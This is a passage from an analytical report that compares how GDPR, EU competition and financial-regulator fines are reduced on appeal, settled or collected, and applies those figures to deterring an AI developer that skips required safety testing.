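| Starting point in the final decision | £30 million | £28 million |
| After a 20% reduction for mitigating factors | £24 million | £22.4 million |
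| After £4 million off for the pandemic | £20 million | £18.4 million |
| Share of the intended fine | 11% | 19% |

Most of the reduction in British Airways' fine came before the first step in the final calculation. The ICO had based its intended fine of £183 million on an unpublished internal procedure that tied fines to turnover. After the airline objected, the ICO dropped the procedure and assessed the seriousness of the breach instead. The £183 million was therefore a poor guide to what the ICO could defend, and the 11% retention ratio reflects the weakness of that figure as much as the airline's success in bargaining it down.

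These cases involved security failures in which the companies were also victims of a crime. A developer that knowingly skipped a required test would have fewer mitigating factors, although it could still challenge how a regulator calculated the fine from its revenue.

### Courts that thought the amount was too high

In December 2019 Germany's federal privacy regulator fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because its call centre gave customer information to anyone who supplied a customer's name and date of birth. The regional court in Bonn agreed that this broke the GDPR, but in November 2020 it cut the fine to €900,000, or 9% of the original amount.

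The court considered the violation minor because the weak check could not have exposed large numbers of customers' data at once. It also criticised the regulator's heavy reliance on turnover, which could produce a very large fine for a small violation by a big company. A frontier developer would probably make the same argument, but a court that sees a missing authentication question as minor might take a different view of releasing a model with known dangers.

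The British and German decisions also date from the GDPR's early years. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board adopted common guidelines for calculating fines, which use turnover to adjust an amount based mainly on the type and seriousness of the violation. EU regulators who follow them should be less likely to announce fines that shrink sharply when first challenged.

In December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut a fine on Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's French warehouses, from €32 million to €15 million. The French regulator had imposed the fine over the company's close monitoring of its workers. Amazon still has to pay 47% of the original fine, a much larger share than in the Bonn case.

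### Fines that held, and one that grew

In March 2026, the same French court upheld in full a €40 million fine on the advertising company Criteo, PPC Land reports. The retention ratio is 100% measured from the regulator's decision, or 67% measured from the €60 million the regulator's investigator had proposed.

Britain's ICO warned TikTok in 2022 that it could face a £27 million fine for its handling of children's data, then imposed £12.7 million in 2023. TikTok appealed, but The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026) reported in September that the company had dropped the appeal and would pay. The agreed payment is 100% of the fine imposed and 47% of the amount in the warning. TikTok also kept the money for more than three years after the decision.

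WhatsApp's fine, by contrast, grew to between 4.5 and 7.5 times the Irish regulator's original proposal after the European board intervened. The fine is still pending, but even if it were cut by three quarters, WhatsApp would owe more than the highest amount first proposed.

| Fine | First figure | Regulator's decision | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Luxembourg | | €746 million | Annulled and sent back |
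| OpenAI, Italy | | €15 million | Annulled |
| British Airways, UK | £183 million | £20 million | £20 million |
| Marriott, UK | £99 million | £18.4 million | £18.4 million |
| 1&1, Germany | | €9.55 million | €900,000 |
| Amazon France Logistique | | €32 million | €15 million |
| Criteo, France | €60 million | €40 million | €40 million |
| TikTok, UK | £27 million | £12.7 million | £12.7 million |
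| WhatsApp, Ireland | €30–50 million | €225 million | Pending |

An average of these ratios would mean little, because the cases are prominent and people tend to write about fines that shrink. But the cases are still useful for seeing when fines are cut. The British cuts came almost entirely before the formal decision, so a study of court judgments alone would have missed them.

### The fines of autumn 2026

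Google had appealed the largest recent Irish fine by 9 November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced the €403 million penalty on 21 September for violations in Google's handling of users' location data from May 2018 to February 2020. Consumer groups had complained in 2018. Google said the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*.

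Companies also appeal smaller fines. Tinder is contesting an €11 million fine that the DPC imposed in October, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026). Adding these two fines to the pending ones on the April list gives about €4.43 billion.

On 14 November the Italian regulator, the Garante, announced an even larger fine of €805 million on Meta. It found that the Facebook app had retrieved photos, videos and related data from around 20 million Italian smartphones without properly informing their owners (Kitson, *Italy slaps Meta with €805m fine*, 2026). It also gave Meta 60 days to switch the feature off (Anadolu Ajansı, *İtalya Verileri Koruma Kurumu, Meta'ya 805 milyon avro ceza kesti*, 2026). The fine is more than two and a half times the €311 million that Alliance Risk counted for all Italian GDPR fines up to May 2026.

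After the OpenAI ruling, an Italian fine on a company with an Irish headquarters looks surprising. Scott (2026), in *Italy's €805M Penalty Against Meta Platforms*, suggests that the fine depends on a legal mechanism that other national regulators could use too. That mechanism may be the EU's older ePrivacy rules, which cover access to information stored on a person's device and fall outside the one-stop-shop. If Meta appeals, it will probably challenge the Garante's authority early on.

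Meta's €805 million fine is too recent to have a retention ratio. If the terms that applied to OpenAI also apply here, Meta has sixty days to appeal or to settle for half, about €402 million. A settlement would produce a low ratio but a quick payment. At a 10% discount rate, €402 million now is worth more to the state than €805 million in eight years.

### How few cases end in a fine

All of these records begin after a regulator has decided to act, and regulators seldom do. In January 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb calculated, from figures the regulators had supplied to the European Data Protection Board, that only 1.3% of cases before EU privacy regulators between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine.

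Ireland fines an even smaller share of cases. Its regulator concluded 11,734 cases in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). The regulator's list of fines contains four from that year, or about one for every 2,900 cases. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in the same year and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000.

The 1.3% figure measures something different from p, the probability of a penalty in the formula for the expected penalty. Using it as p would reduce the €93 million in the earlier example, which assumed a one-in-five chance, to about €6 million. Many cases are complaints about small matters, and some involve no violation at all, so a serious violation that reaches a regulator has a higher than 1.3% chance of ending in a fine. On the other hand, the figure leaves out violations that nobody reports.

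Regulators also differ widely in the size and number of fines they impose. In Alliance Risk's data, the average fine is about €109 million in Ireland and €428,000 in Germany. Spain has imposed 1,070 fines totaling only €137 million. Ireland comes closer to Becker's inexpensive policy of rare but enormous fines, except that companies can postpone paying Irish fines for years.

A frontier developer is much more visible than the average company in these statistics. Regulators in several countries opened cases on OpenAI within a few years of ChatGPT's release, and one fined the company. That suggests p is far higher than 1.3% for a public product. The same inference doesn't apply to a test that a developer quietly skips before release, because no user is in a position to complain about it.

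## Court records: European competition fines

The European Commission has fined companies for breaking competition law since the 1960s, so there is a much longer record of finished appeals in competition cases than under the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. The General Court and then the Court of Justice hear those appeals, and the same two EU courts would hear a developer's appeal against a Commission fine under the AI Act.

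Most of these fines punish cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Most of the rest punish abuse of a dominant position, in which one powerful company shuts out its rivals. A developer that skips a safety test on its own is more like a company abusing its dominance, because neither has a co-conspirator who might report it.

### How the Commission calculates a fine

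The Commission sets fines under guidelines it adopted in 2006. It takes up to 30% of the company's annual sales of the products involved, depending on how serious the violation was, and multiplies that by the number of years the violation lasted. For a cartel it adds another 15% to 25% of one year's sales, so that even a short-lived cartel is expensive. It raises the total for aggravating factors, such as a repeat offence, and lowers it for mitigating ones. The fine can't exceed 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

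Cartel members can then earn discounts. The first to report the cartel pays nothing. The next company to bring significant new evidence gets 30% to 50% off, the one after that 20% to 30%, and any others up to 20%. A company that admits its part and settles gets a further 10% off.

Take an invented cartel member with €200 million a year in affected sales and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover.

| Step | Calculation | Running total |
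|---|---|---|
| Share of affected sales | 20% of €200 million | €40 million |
| Duration | four years | €160 million |
| Extra amount for a cartel | 20% of €200 million | €200 million |
| Cap | 10% of €1.5 billion | €150 million |
| Leniency and settlement | 40% and 10% off | €75 million |

The headline penalty here is €75 million. The discounts halve what the company pays, but they don't lower the retention ratio because they are applied before the fine is announced. Such discounts are very common. Geradin and Sadrak's *The EU Competition Law Fining System* examined 110 cartel decisions from January 2000 to March 2017 and found some form of leniency in 88% of them.

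The cap limits fines less often than news reports suggest. The European Commission's *Cartel Statistics* (2021) covers 361 fines that the Commission calculated under its 2006 guidelines by the end of 2019, excluding companies with full immunity. Of these fines, 55% were below 1% of the company's worldwide turnover, and only 7% were between 9% and 10%. The companies near the cap were probably specialised firms that made most of their money from the product in question. A developer that earns nearly all its revenue from one family of models would be more like these firms than like a conglomerate.

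### Paying while the appeal continues

In Ireland, an appeal automatically suspends a data protection fine. A challenge to a European Commission fine does not automatically suspend it, and in principle neither does a further appeal to the Court of Justice, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026).

The company normally has three months to pay. If it challenges the fine in court, it can pay provisionally, and the Commission holds the money until the case ends. Or it can supply a bank guarantee instead and, if it loses, pay the fine plus interest at the European Central Bank's main refinancing rate plus 1.5 percentage points. A company that does neither owes interest at 3.5 points above the central bank's rate, and the Commission can start collecting. When a company that has paid wins its case, the Commission has to return the money with interest, as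 the Court of Justice confirmed in 2021 in a case brought by the envelope maker Printeos.

These rules take away much of the profit from delay. Suppose a court upholds a €100 million fine after five years, and the company can earn 10% a year on its money. If the central bank's rate is 2.5%, the company owes 4% a year in simple interest, and a bank might charge another 1% a year for the guarantee.

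| How the company handles a €100 million fine | Cost in today's money |
|---|---|
| Suspended during an appeal, no interest | €62 million |
| Bank guarantee, with interest | €78 million |
| Provisional payment | €100 million |

In the earlier example, a €1 billion headline penalty shrank to an expected penalty of €93 million. The guarantee would raise the expected penalty to about €117 million, and provisional payment would raise it to €150 million. Neither requires the regulator to catch more offenders or announce a larger fine.

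But the interest rate depends on the central bank, not on what the company could earn with the money. For a developer that can earn 20% a year, the fine with a guarantee costs only about €51 million in today's money. The fastest-growing companies therefore still gain a lot by waiting to pay, unless the bank issuing the guarantee demands so much collateral that they can't freely use the money.

Interest also doesn't compensate for the years before the decision. A study for the European Commission (2024) found that between May 2004 and the end of 2022, the Commission took an average of 4.47 years to reach a decision on anticompetitive agreements and 4.67 years on abuse of dominance, counting from the first investigative step or formal complaint. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a delay of 4.67 years reduces the present value of a fine by about 36%, even if the company pays on the due date.

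### Companies often win something, but most of the money remains

The competition lawyer Damien Gerard counted how cartel cases ended in the EU courts between 1995 and 2009, and Wolters Kluwer's *EU Cartel Law* reports his results. He counted each court case separately, and one cartel decision can lead to many cases because each company can bring its own.

| General Court outcome | 1995–2005 | 2006–2009 |
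|---|---|---|
| Full annulment | 14 | 9 |
| Partial annulment or lower fine | 127 | 15 |
| Company lost | 85 | 32 |
| Total | 226 | 56 |

Companies succeeded at least in part in 165 of the 282 cases, or 59%, but 142 of those wins were only partial. The success rate fell from 62% in the first period to 43% in the second. At the Court of Justice, which considers only points of law, companies succeeded at least in part in 10 of 64 cases.

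The results are different when measured in money. The Commission's cartel statistics list the fines it imposed from 1990 to April 2021 and the amounts remaining after court judgments up to then.

| Year of the Commission's decision | Fines imposed | After court judgments | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | €0.54 billion | €0.34 billion | 64% |
| 1995–1999 | €0.29 billion | €0.27 billion | 93% |
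| 2000–2004 | €3.46 billion | €3.16 billion | 91% |
| 2005–2009 | €9.36 billion | €7.86 billion | 84% |
| 2010–2014 | €7.92 billion | €7.60 billion | 96% |
| 2015–2019 | €8.31 billion | €8.23 billion | 99% |
| 2020–April 2021 | €0.34 billion | €0.34 billion | 100% |
| Total | €30.21 billion | €27.80 billion | 92% |

The last few rows overstate how much of the fines survived, because many appeals were still pending in April 2021 and the table counts those fines in full. The older rows are more reliable. The judgments that Gerard counted mostly concerned decisions from about 1990 to 2004. Companies won something in well over half of those cases, but the courts removed only 12% of the fines from those years.

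Partial wins account for much of this gap. The 88% also includes fines that nobody appealed, which have a retention ratio of 100%. If appealed fines made up half of the total value, for instance, their ratio would be 76%. The ratio for appealed fines is more relevant to a developer that intends to appeal, though it may not be representative because companies choose which fines to contest.

The share upheld is almost the same when fines for abuse of dominance are counted along with cartel fines. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) gives the Commission's own total of more than €42 billion in competition fines since May 2004, of which the courts had upheld about €37 billion, again 88%.

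The Commission's study counted judgments only up to 14 December 2023, nine months before the General Court annulled a €1.49 billion fine on Google. If the €37 billion included that fine, the share upheld falls to about 85%. But the €42 billion leaves out fines that the Commission reimposed after a court had annulled the original ones. In 2017 it reimposed fines totalling €776 million on a group of air cargo carriers, according to the European Commission's *Cartels cases statistics*, after the General Court had annulled its 2010 decision.

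Such repeats are normal in cartel cases. The Commission later reimposed fines in all nine cases from 2006 to 2009 that Gerard lists as full annulments. It also reimposed a fine of €4.7 million on Printeos in 2017. A table that stops at the court's judgment would show each of these fines as zero. The Commission has time to try again because the limitation period stops running while the courts hear a case.

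More recent success rates are less clear. The law firm Paul, Weiss cites research from 2017 in which almost 25% of competition appeals to the General Court led to a lower fine. Gerard's 59% also includes annulments and covers only cartels, so the difference doesn't show that the court has become stricter with companies. Paul, Weiss concludes that challenging a fine is often financially worthwhile. Law firms earn money from appeals, but the arithmetic supports this conclusion. A one-in-four chance of even a 10% cut to a €1 billion fine is worth €25 million, which would cover substantial legal fees, and the courts hardly ever raise a fine.

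### What the 27% figure counts

*Mapping Reversals* (Schrepel and Parrish, 2025) covers all 241 competition judgments the Court of Justice gave between November 2014 and November 2024, when Margrethe Vestager was the EU's competition commissioner. Of these, 91 concerned decisions the Commission first issued under Vestager, and the court at least partly overruled 25 of them, or 27.47%.

The 27.47% rate includes reversals in cases that involved no fine, so it doesn't measure the chance of getting a fine reduced. Eleven of the 25 reversals concerned state aid, meaning subsidies from governments, where the Commission can order a company to repay the subsidy but doesn't fine it. Another two concerned mergers. Only twelve were antitrust cases, the category that includes cartels and abuse of dominance, and three of those were about surprise inspections at French supermarket groups, before any fine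 existed. The paper's summary describes 27.47% as the rate for antitrust decisions, but its detailed counts give 12 out of 35, or 34%.

Counting judgments on decisions made before Vestager took office, the Commission lost 30 of the period's 122 antitrust judgments, or 24.6%. Even this rate doesn't measure how much the fines fell. The court "partly overruled" the Commission in the case of the telecoms group Altice, which had received two fines of €62.25 million each, one for failing to notify a merger and one for carrying it out too early. The court lowered one of them to €52.9 million because the Commission hadn't explained why a one-off violation deserved the same fine as a continuing one. Altice still owed 92.5% of the original total. Of the cases here, this is perhaps the closest to that of a developer releasing a model before completing a required step.

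Schrepel and Parrish left out General Court judgments, so they miss any annulment that was not appealed to the Court of Justice. The effect is large for abuse of dominance. They correctly report that the Court of Justice had overruled none of Vestager's abuse-of-dominance decisions, but by then the General Court had annulled two of the biggest, which had fined Qualcomm and Google almost €2.5 billion in total. Schrepel and Parrish acknowledge that their method probably favours the Commission, which they think appeals its defeats more systematically than companies do.

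Their data are more useful for explaining the reversals. Fifteen of the 30 antitrust losses were purely procedural, ten were about the substance and five involved both. The procedural losses mostly concerned the rights of companies under investigation, or differences between the charges the Commission first sent a company and the final decision. Only four losses were due to how the Commission had calculated a fine. Disputes over the amount mostly end at the General Court, which can substitute its own figure without finding that the Commission made a legal error.

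### Intel: from €1.06 billion to €237 million

The Commission began investigating Intel in 2004 after complaints from its rival AMD, and the violation it punished ran from October 2002 to December 2007, according to LexBlog. The Commission objected to rebates that Intel gave computer makers for buying all or nearly all of their processors from Intel. It also objected to Intel's payments to HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, limit or drop particular products with AMD chips. Lawyers call such payments "naked restrictions" because their only purpose is to hurt a competitor.

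| Date | Event | Fine | Years since first fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | The Commission fines Intel for both practices | €1.06 billion | 0 |
| June 2014 | The General Court rejects Intel's appeal | €1.06 billion | 5.1 |
| September 2017 | The Court of Justice sends the case back | €1.06 billion | 8.3 |
| January 2022 | The General Court annuls the rebate findings and the whole fine | 0 | 12.7 |
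| September 2023 | The Commission fines Intel for the naked restrictions alone | €376 million | 14.4 |
| October 2024 | The Court of Justice upholds the 2022 annulment | €376 million | 15.4 |
| December 2025 | The General Court lowers the new fine | €237 million | 16.6 |

The 2022 judgment left the findings on naked restrictions in place. The court still annulled Intel's entire €1.06 billion fine because it couldn't tell how much was for those restrictions, according to the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026). For the next twenty months, Intel owed nothing for the restrictions, even though it could no longer dispute them. The Commission could have avoided this by setting a separate fine for each practice in 2009, as the Italian regulator did in its €15 million penalty against OpenAI.

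The Commission appealed to restore the original fine and issued the smaller one while that appeal was pending. It lost the appeal a year later, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (2024).

Intel then argued that the Commission should have repeated the whole procedure before imposing a second fine. The General Court disagreed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025), the Commission only had to recalculate the fine for conduct that the courts had already confirmed. Intel also complained about how long the courts had taken. The judges held that this did not affect the fine, although a company can sue for damages if a court's delay causes it a loss.

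Intel saved €823 million, of which €684 million came from the failure of the rebate findings and €139 million from the 37% cut in 2025. Whether a rebate shuts out a competitor depends on economic evidence about costs and market coverage, which the two sides disputed for more than a decade. A naked restriction, such as paying a customer not to sell a rival's product, is much easier to prove and condemn. In a case about AI safety, a charge that a developer never ran a required test would probably hold up, as the naked restriction findings did. A charge that its tests were inadequate, or that the risk it took was unreasonable, would depend on disputed expert evidence and be more likely to fail on appeal.

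Interest adds to the cost of a failed decision. If a company provisionally paid €1.06 billion in 2009 and got it back twelve and a half years later, simple interest at 4% would be €530 million. This only compensates the company for losing the use of its money, but it is more than twice the fine that Intel was left with. A regulator with a small budget might hesitate to risk a bill that large.

### Google, Qualcomm and Credit Suisse

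Google has taken three large Commission fines to court, with different results. The first, €2.42 billion in 2017, was for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. The Court of Justice upheld it in full in September 2024.

The second concerned Android. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for making phone manufacturers promote its search engine and browser. In 2022 the General Court threw out the part of the case about payments to manufacturers and mobile networks for installing no other search service. The court itself set a new fine of €4.125 billion, only €218 million lower. The Court of Justice confirmed that amount in July 2026, almost eight years after the original decision.

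Like Intel, Google successfully challenged the finding against one of several practices that the Commission had punished with a single fine. Intel's fine was annulled and later replaced with a much smaller one, while Google's fell by 5%. One difference is that the judges considered Google's remaining practices part of the same strategy and serious enough to justify nearly the whole amount. They also set the new fine themselves, so the Commission didn't have to issue a new decision that Google could appeal. A developer that wins part of its case can't count on a proportionate cut, because the reduction may be larger or smaller.

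The third Google fine, from 2019, was €1.49 billion for restrictive clauses in contracts with websites that used Google's AdSense search advertising. The General Court annulled it in September 2024. The judges agreed with most of the Commission's findings but held that it hadn't considered all the relevant circumstances when it assessed how long the clauses tied websites to Google.

The Commission fined Qualcomm €997 million in 2018 for paying Apple to use only its chips. The General Court annulled this fine too, in June 2022, partly because the Commission had kept inadequate records of meetings with other companies. The court also faulted the Commission's analysis for not considering that Apple had no technical alternative to Qualcomm's chips for most of the devices in question.

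In December 2021 the Commission fined Credit Suisse €83 million for taking part in a foreign exchange trading cartel. The other banks had all settled. The Commission had estimated each bank's relevant sales with a standard formula, although Credit Suisse had supplied more detailed figures. In July 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission had to use the best available data. It cut the fine to €28.9 million but left the cartel finding in place. The reduction was 65%, compared with the 10% discount Credit Suisse would have received for settling. Most banks that go to court do far less well. In March 2025 the same court dismissed all six challenges to the Commission's decision on a government bond cartel and made only marginal corrections to the fines.

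| Fine | Announced | Latest amount | Retention ratio | Years to latest judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | €2,420 million | €2,420 million | 100% | 7.2 |
| Google Android | €4,343 million | €4,125 million | 95% | 8.0 |
| Credit Suisse | €83 million | €29 million | 35% | 3.6 |
| Intel | €1,060 million | €237 million | 22% | 16.6 |
| Google AdSense | €1,490 million | 0 | 0% | 5.5 |
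| Qualcomm | €997 million | 0 | 0% | 4.4 |
| All six | €10,393 million | €6,811 million | 66% | |

The Commission's record in these six cases looks very poor or fairly good, depending on the measure. The courts upheld only one of the six fines in full (17%). On average, the Commission kept 42% of each fine it announced. It kept 66% of the total value, but only 44% if Android is excluded.

The ratio by value is the right one for estimating how much money the EU will eventually receive. The average of the individual ratios is more useful to a developer that expects a single large fine, because it will get only one result from this range, and a €4 billion fine that held up for Google doesn't change another company's odds. But 42% is surely too low as a general estimate, because these are famous cases, two of them famous largely because the Commission lost. The long-run figure of 88% is too high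 for the same developer, since it includes hundreds of much smaller cartel fines, some of which nobody appealed. Something between 60% and 80% seems a reasonable guess for a large, contested fine on one company, although six cases and a set of cartel totals are too little data for a precise estimate.

A new law might do worse than that at first. After the Credit Suisse judgment, which neither side appealed, the Commission changed how it calculates fines in financial cartels, so another bank is unlikely to win the same way. The cartel figures weakly support the idea that regulators learn from such defeats. The Commission kept 64% of the value of its fines from 1990 to 1994 and 96% of those from 2010 to 2014. The share it kept didn't rise steadily, and fell to 84% for decisions from 2005 to 2009, when fines were much larger than before and the Commission had just rewritten its guidelines.

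## Settlement and collection records: financial penalties

The European Commission announces a competition fine and then defends it in court, whereas financial regulators usually negotiate with the company in private and then announce an amount it has already agreed to pay. Most of the reduction happens before any figure is public, which is partly why financial regulators' fines seem to shrink so little after they are announced.

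### Britain's fixed discount

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, takes 30% off the punitive part of a penalty if the firm settles before the FCA issues a formal warning notice. To calculate the penalty, the FCA first takes away any profit the firm made from the violation. It then adds a punitive amount, often based on revenue from the business concerned, adjusts this amount for aggravating and mitigating factors and for deterrence, and applies the discount last.

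In October 2024, for example, the FCA fined Starling Bank £28.96 million. The fine combined the full £959,426 that the bank had gained with a punitive amount that the FCA cut from £40 million to £28 million. Starling had agreed in 2021 not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls against financial crime, but it went on to open more than 54,000 such accounts. A developer that promised to hold back a model until its safeguards improved, and then released it anyway, would be in a similar position.

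The settlement discount probably weakens deterrence very little. Suppose a firm faces a £100 million fine, all of it punitive. It can settle for £70 million now, or go to the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears challenges to FCA decisions, and pay nothing until the tribunal rules. If that takes three years and the firm has a 10% chance of escaping the fine altogether, contesting it costs an average of £68 million in today's money at a 10% discount rate. Legal fees would cancel out the £2 million difference. The settlement discount therefore saves the firm roughly what it could have saved by fighting, and the FCA gets its money three years sooner.

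Barclays contested its fine for much longer. In 2013 the FCA proposed fining it £50 million over its 2008 emergency fundraising, when the bank agreed to pay Qatari investors £322 million in fees without properly telling the market. The FCA paused the case during criminal proceedings over the same events, then confirmed the £50 million in 2022. Barclays challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal but withdrew in November 2024, and the FCA lowered the fine to £40 million.

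The retention ratio is 80%, but at a 10% discount rate, £40 million in 2024 was worth only £14 million in 2013, or 28% of the amount first proposed. The regulator caused much of the delay between those years by waiting for the criminal courts.

Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, won a larger reduction. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in finance, because he had approved a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 but cut the fine to £1.1 million, or 61% of the original, mainly because Barclays had since withheld deferred pay that the FCA had counted as income. The tribunal largely agreed with the FCA about his conduct.

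### How the SEC settles

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no fixed discount for settling. Its staff tell a company which charges they intend to recommend, the company responds, and the two sides negotiate. The SEC's commissioners then vote on the proposed settlement. The SEC typically announces the charges and the agreed penalty on the same day, and the company has traditionally neither admitted nor denied the findings. A listed company may settle partly to end the uncertainty, because its market value can fall by more than the penalty.

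The SEC doesn't publish the amount its staff first asked for, so a settled penalty has a retention ratio of 100% almost by definition. In its release for the 2025 fiscal year, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC mentions lower penalties for companies that reported themselves, cooperated or fixed the problem, and says that some faced no action at all, but it doesn't give the size of the reductions. The SEC also closed 1,095 investigations without action that year, compared with 303 new standalone cases. Companies under investigation therefore often pay nothing, though many of the closed investigations may have found no violation.

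In a contested case, outsiders can see the bargaining because both sides have to propose a penalty to the judge. The SEC sued the cryptocurrency company Ripple in December 2020 for selling its XRP tokens without registering them as securities. In 2023, Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's direct sales to institutions had broken the law but its sales on public exchanges had not.

| Stage | Amount |
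|---|---|
| The SEC's request, March 2024 | about $1.95 billion |
| Ripple's counter-proposal, April 2024 | at most $10 million |
| Court order, August 2024 | $125 million |
| Settlement proposed by both sides, May 2025 | $50 million |
| Final penalty, August 2025 | $125 million |

The final penalty equaled the amount the court ordered, which was 6% of what the SEC had requested. A regulator loses little by asking a judge for too much, so the 6% figure, like the 11% for British Airways, is not very informative.

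More than half of the SEC's request was disgorgement, meaning the profits from a violation, plus interest. The judge refused to order any because the SEC had not shown that the institutional buyers lost money. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in June 2026, when it ruled against Ongkaruck Sripetch, a penny-stock trader who had made the same argument about $4.1 million in profits. According to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026), the court held that disgorgement is measured by the defendant's gain and that the SEC doesn't have to prove any loss to victims.

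In an AI law, disgorgement would directly target the profit from an early release, even if the release harmed nobody. But it includes no multiplier for violations that go undetected, so it can't remove the expected gain on its own.

In the unusual case in the last two rows of the table, the SEC wanted to settle for $50 million after a change of government and return the other $75 million to Ripple. Judge Torres refused to alter the judgment because the parties couldn't set aside a court's final order just by agreeing to. Both sides then dropped their appeals.

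### What the SEC orders and what it collects

The SEC's annual totals combine penalties with disgorgement. The figures up to 2025 come from a table by Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026), three lawyers at Sidley Austin, and those for 2026 come from the SEC (2026). Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Penalties | Disgorgement and interest | Total ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.46 billion | $2.40 billion | $3.85 billion |
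| 2022 | $4.19 billion | $2.25 billion | $6.44 billion |
| 2023 | $1.58 billion | $3.37 billion | $4.95 billion |
| 2024 | $2.10 billion | $6.09 billion | $8.19 billion |
| 2025 | $7.21 billion | $10.76 billion | $17.97 billion |
| 2026 | $0.34 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.10 billion |

The totals for the two record years are misleading because each came mostly from one case. In 2025, $14.9 billion came from a case the SEC filed in 2009 over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. Excluding that case and sums that defendants were already paying under other court orders, the total was $2.7 billion, or 15% of the headline figure. In 2024, more than half the total came from Terraform Labs, a bankrupt cryptocurrency company. *Significant Drop in SEC Enforcement Actions, Financial Remedies Reach Historic High* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) explains that Terraform's payments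 to investors and creditors would count towards the $4.47 billion it owed, so the SEC might receive none of it.

The SEC stopped publishing its collection rate in 2019, according to Slashdot's *SEC Writes Off $10 Billion in Fines It Can't Collect*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the SEC for Congress, and its *Financial Audit* (2024) puts collections at $2.85 billion in fiscal year 2023 and $1.70 billion in fiscal year 2024.

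Dividing each year's collections by its orders gives 58% for 2023 and 21% for 2024. The Journal's figure for 2024 was 23%. Without Terraform, the rate is 46% for 2024 and 52% for the two years combined. These percentages are rough because some of the money collected each year comes from earlier orders, and the accounts leave out anything defendants must pay to a court or receiver.

Older figures are similar. The SEC collected 60% of the $14.6 billion it was owed from 2009 to 2013 and 55% of the $20 billion from the next five years, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Some Securities Fraudsters Escape Paying SEC Fines*. The law firm Stradley Ronon's *SEC Writes Off $10 Billion in Fines It Can't Collect* (2024) puts the usual collection rate at about two thirds. Estimates for earlier years are much less reliable. A GAO review found a collection rate of 14% for disgorgement ordered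 between 1995 and 2001, but it also found so many errors in the SEC's database that it couldn't determine the true figure.

Much of the money the SEC fails to collect is owed by collapsed companies and by people running frauds, who have usually spent or hidden it by the time the SEC wins. A frontier developer therefore shouldn't conclude that it has a 40% chance of not paying. In September 2024 defendants owed the SEC $2.09 billion, and the agency expected not to collect 76% of it. That balance is what remains after everyone able and willing to pay has done so. Writing off a debt is an accounting step, and SEC staff keep trying to collect afterward, according to Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *WSJ* (2019).

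Collection rates can be low even when a large company is able to pay. The SEC collected only 28% of what it ordered in 2018, partly because its $1.7 billion settlement with the Brazilian oil company Petrobras gave the company credit for money it was paying to shareholders and to other authorities.

The accounts also suggest that solvent firms pay promptly. On 27 September 2022 the SEC announced more than $1.1 billion in penalties against Wall Street firms whose employees had discussed business on private messaging apps. Three days later, at the end of the fiscal year, the SEC was owed $1.65 billion that it expected to collect. A year later that amount had fallen to $466 million. The accounts don't name the payers, but payments from these firms probably explain most of the drop, since settled SEC orders usually require payment within weeks.

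A collection rate close to 100% is a reasonable assumption for a large company with money in the bank once the penalty is final, but a poor one if the penalty or damages award is more than the company can afford.

The fall in new penalties matters more to such a company than the collection rate. The SEC ordered $343 million in penalties in 2026, down from $1.3 billion in 2025, excluding the Stanford case. The number of standalone cases fell by only 22%, so most of the decline came from smaller penalties.

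### Jarkesy and the right to a jury

Until 2024 the SEC could bring a fraud case before one of its own judges instead of a federal court. It imposed a $300,000 penalty on the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm this way. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that imposing the penalty without a jury violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that English common-law courts used to hear.

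*FCC v. AT&T* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, describes three steps in the court's reasoning. First, a civil penalty punishes the defendant, and punishment was traditionally a matter for common-law courts. Second, securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud. Third, the case fell outside the "public rights" exception, which covers areas such as taxes, immigration and patents, where Congress can let an agency decide.

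Justice Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 laws that let agencies impose penalties. Lower courts soon disagreed about how broadly the ruling applied. In 2025 one appeals court applied similar reasoning to the Labor Department, which had used its own judges to penalise a New Jersey farm, Sun Valley Orchards, over its treatment of foreign workers.

The dispute that reached the Supreme Court began when mobile phone companies sold access to their customers' location data. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered T-Mobile to pay about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. All four paid, then challenged the penalties in court. One appeals court threw out AT&T's penalty because of *Jarkesy*, while two others upheld the rest.

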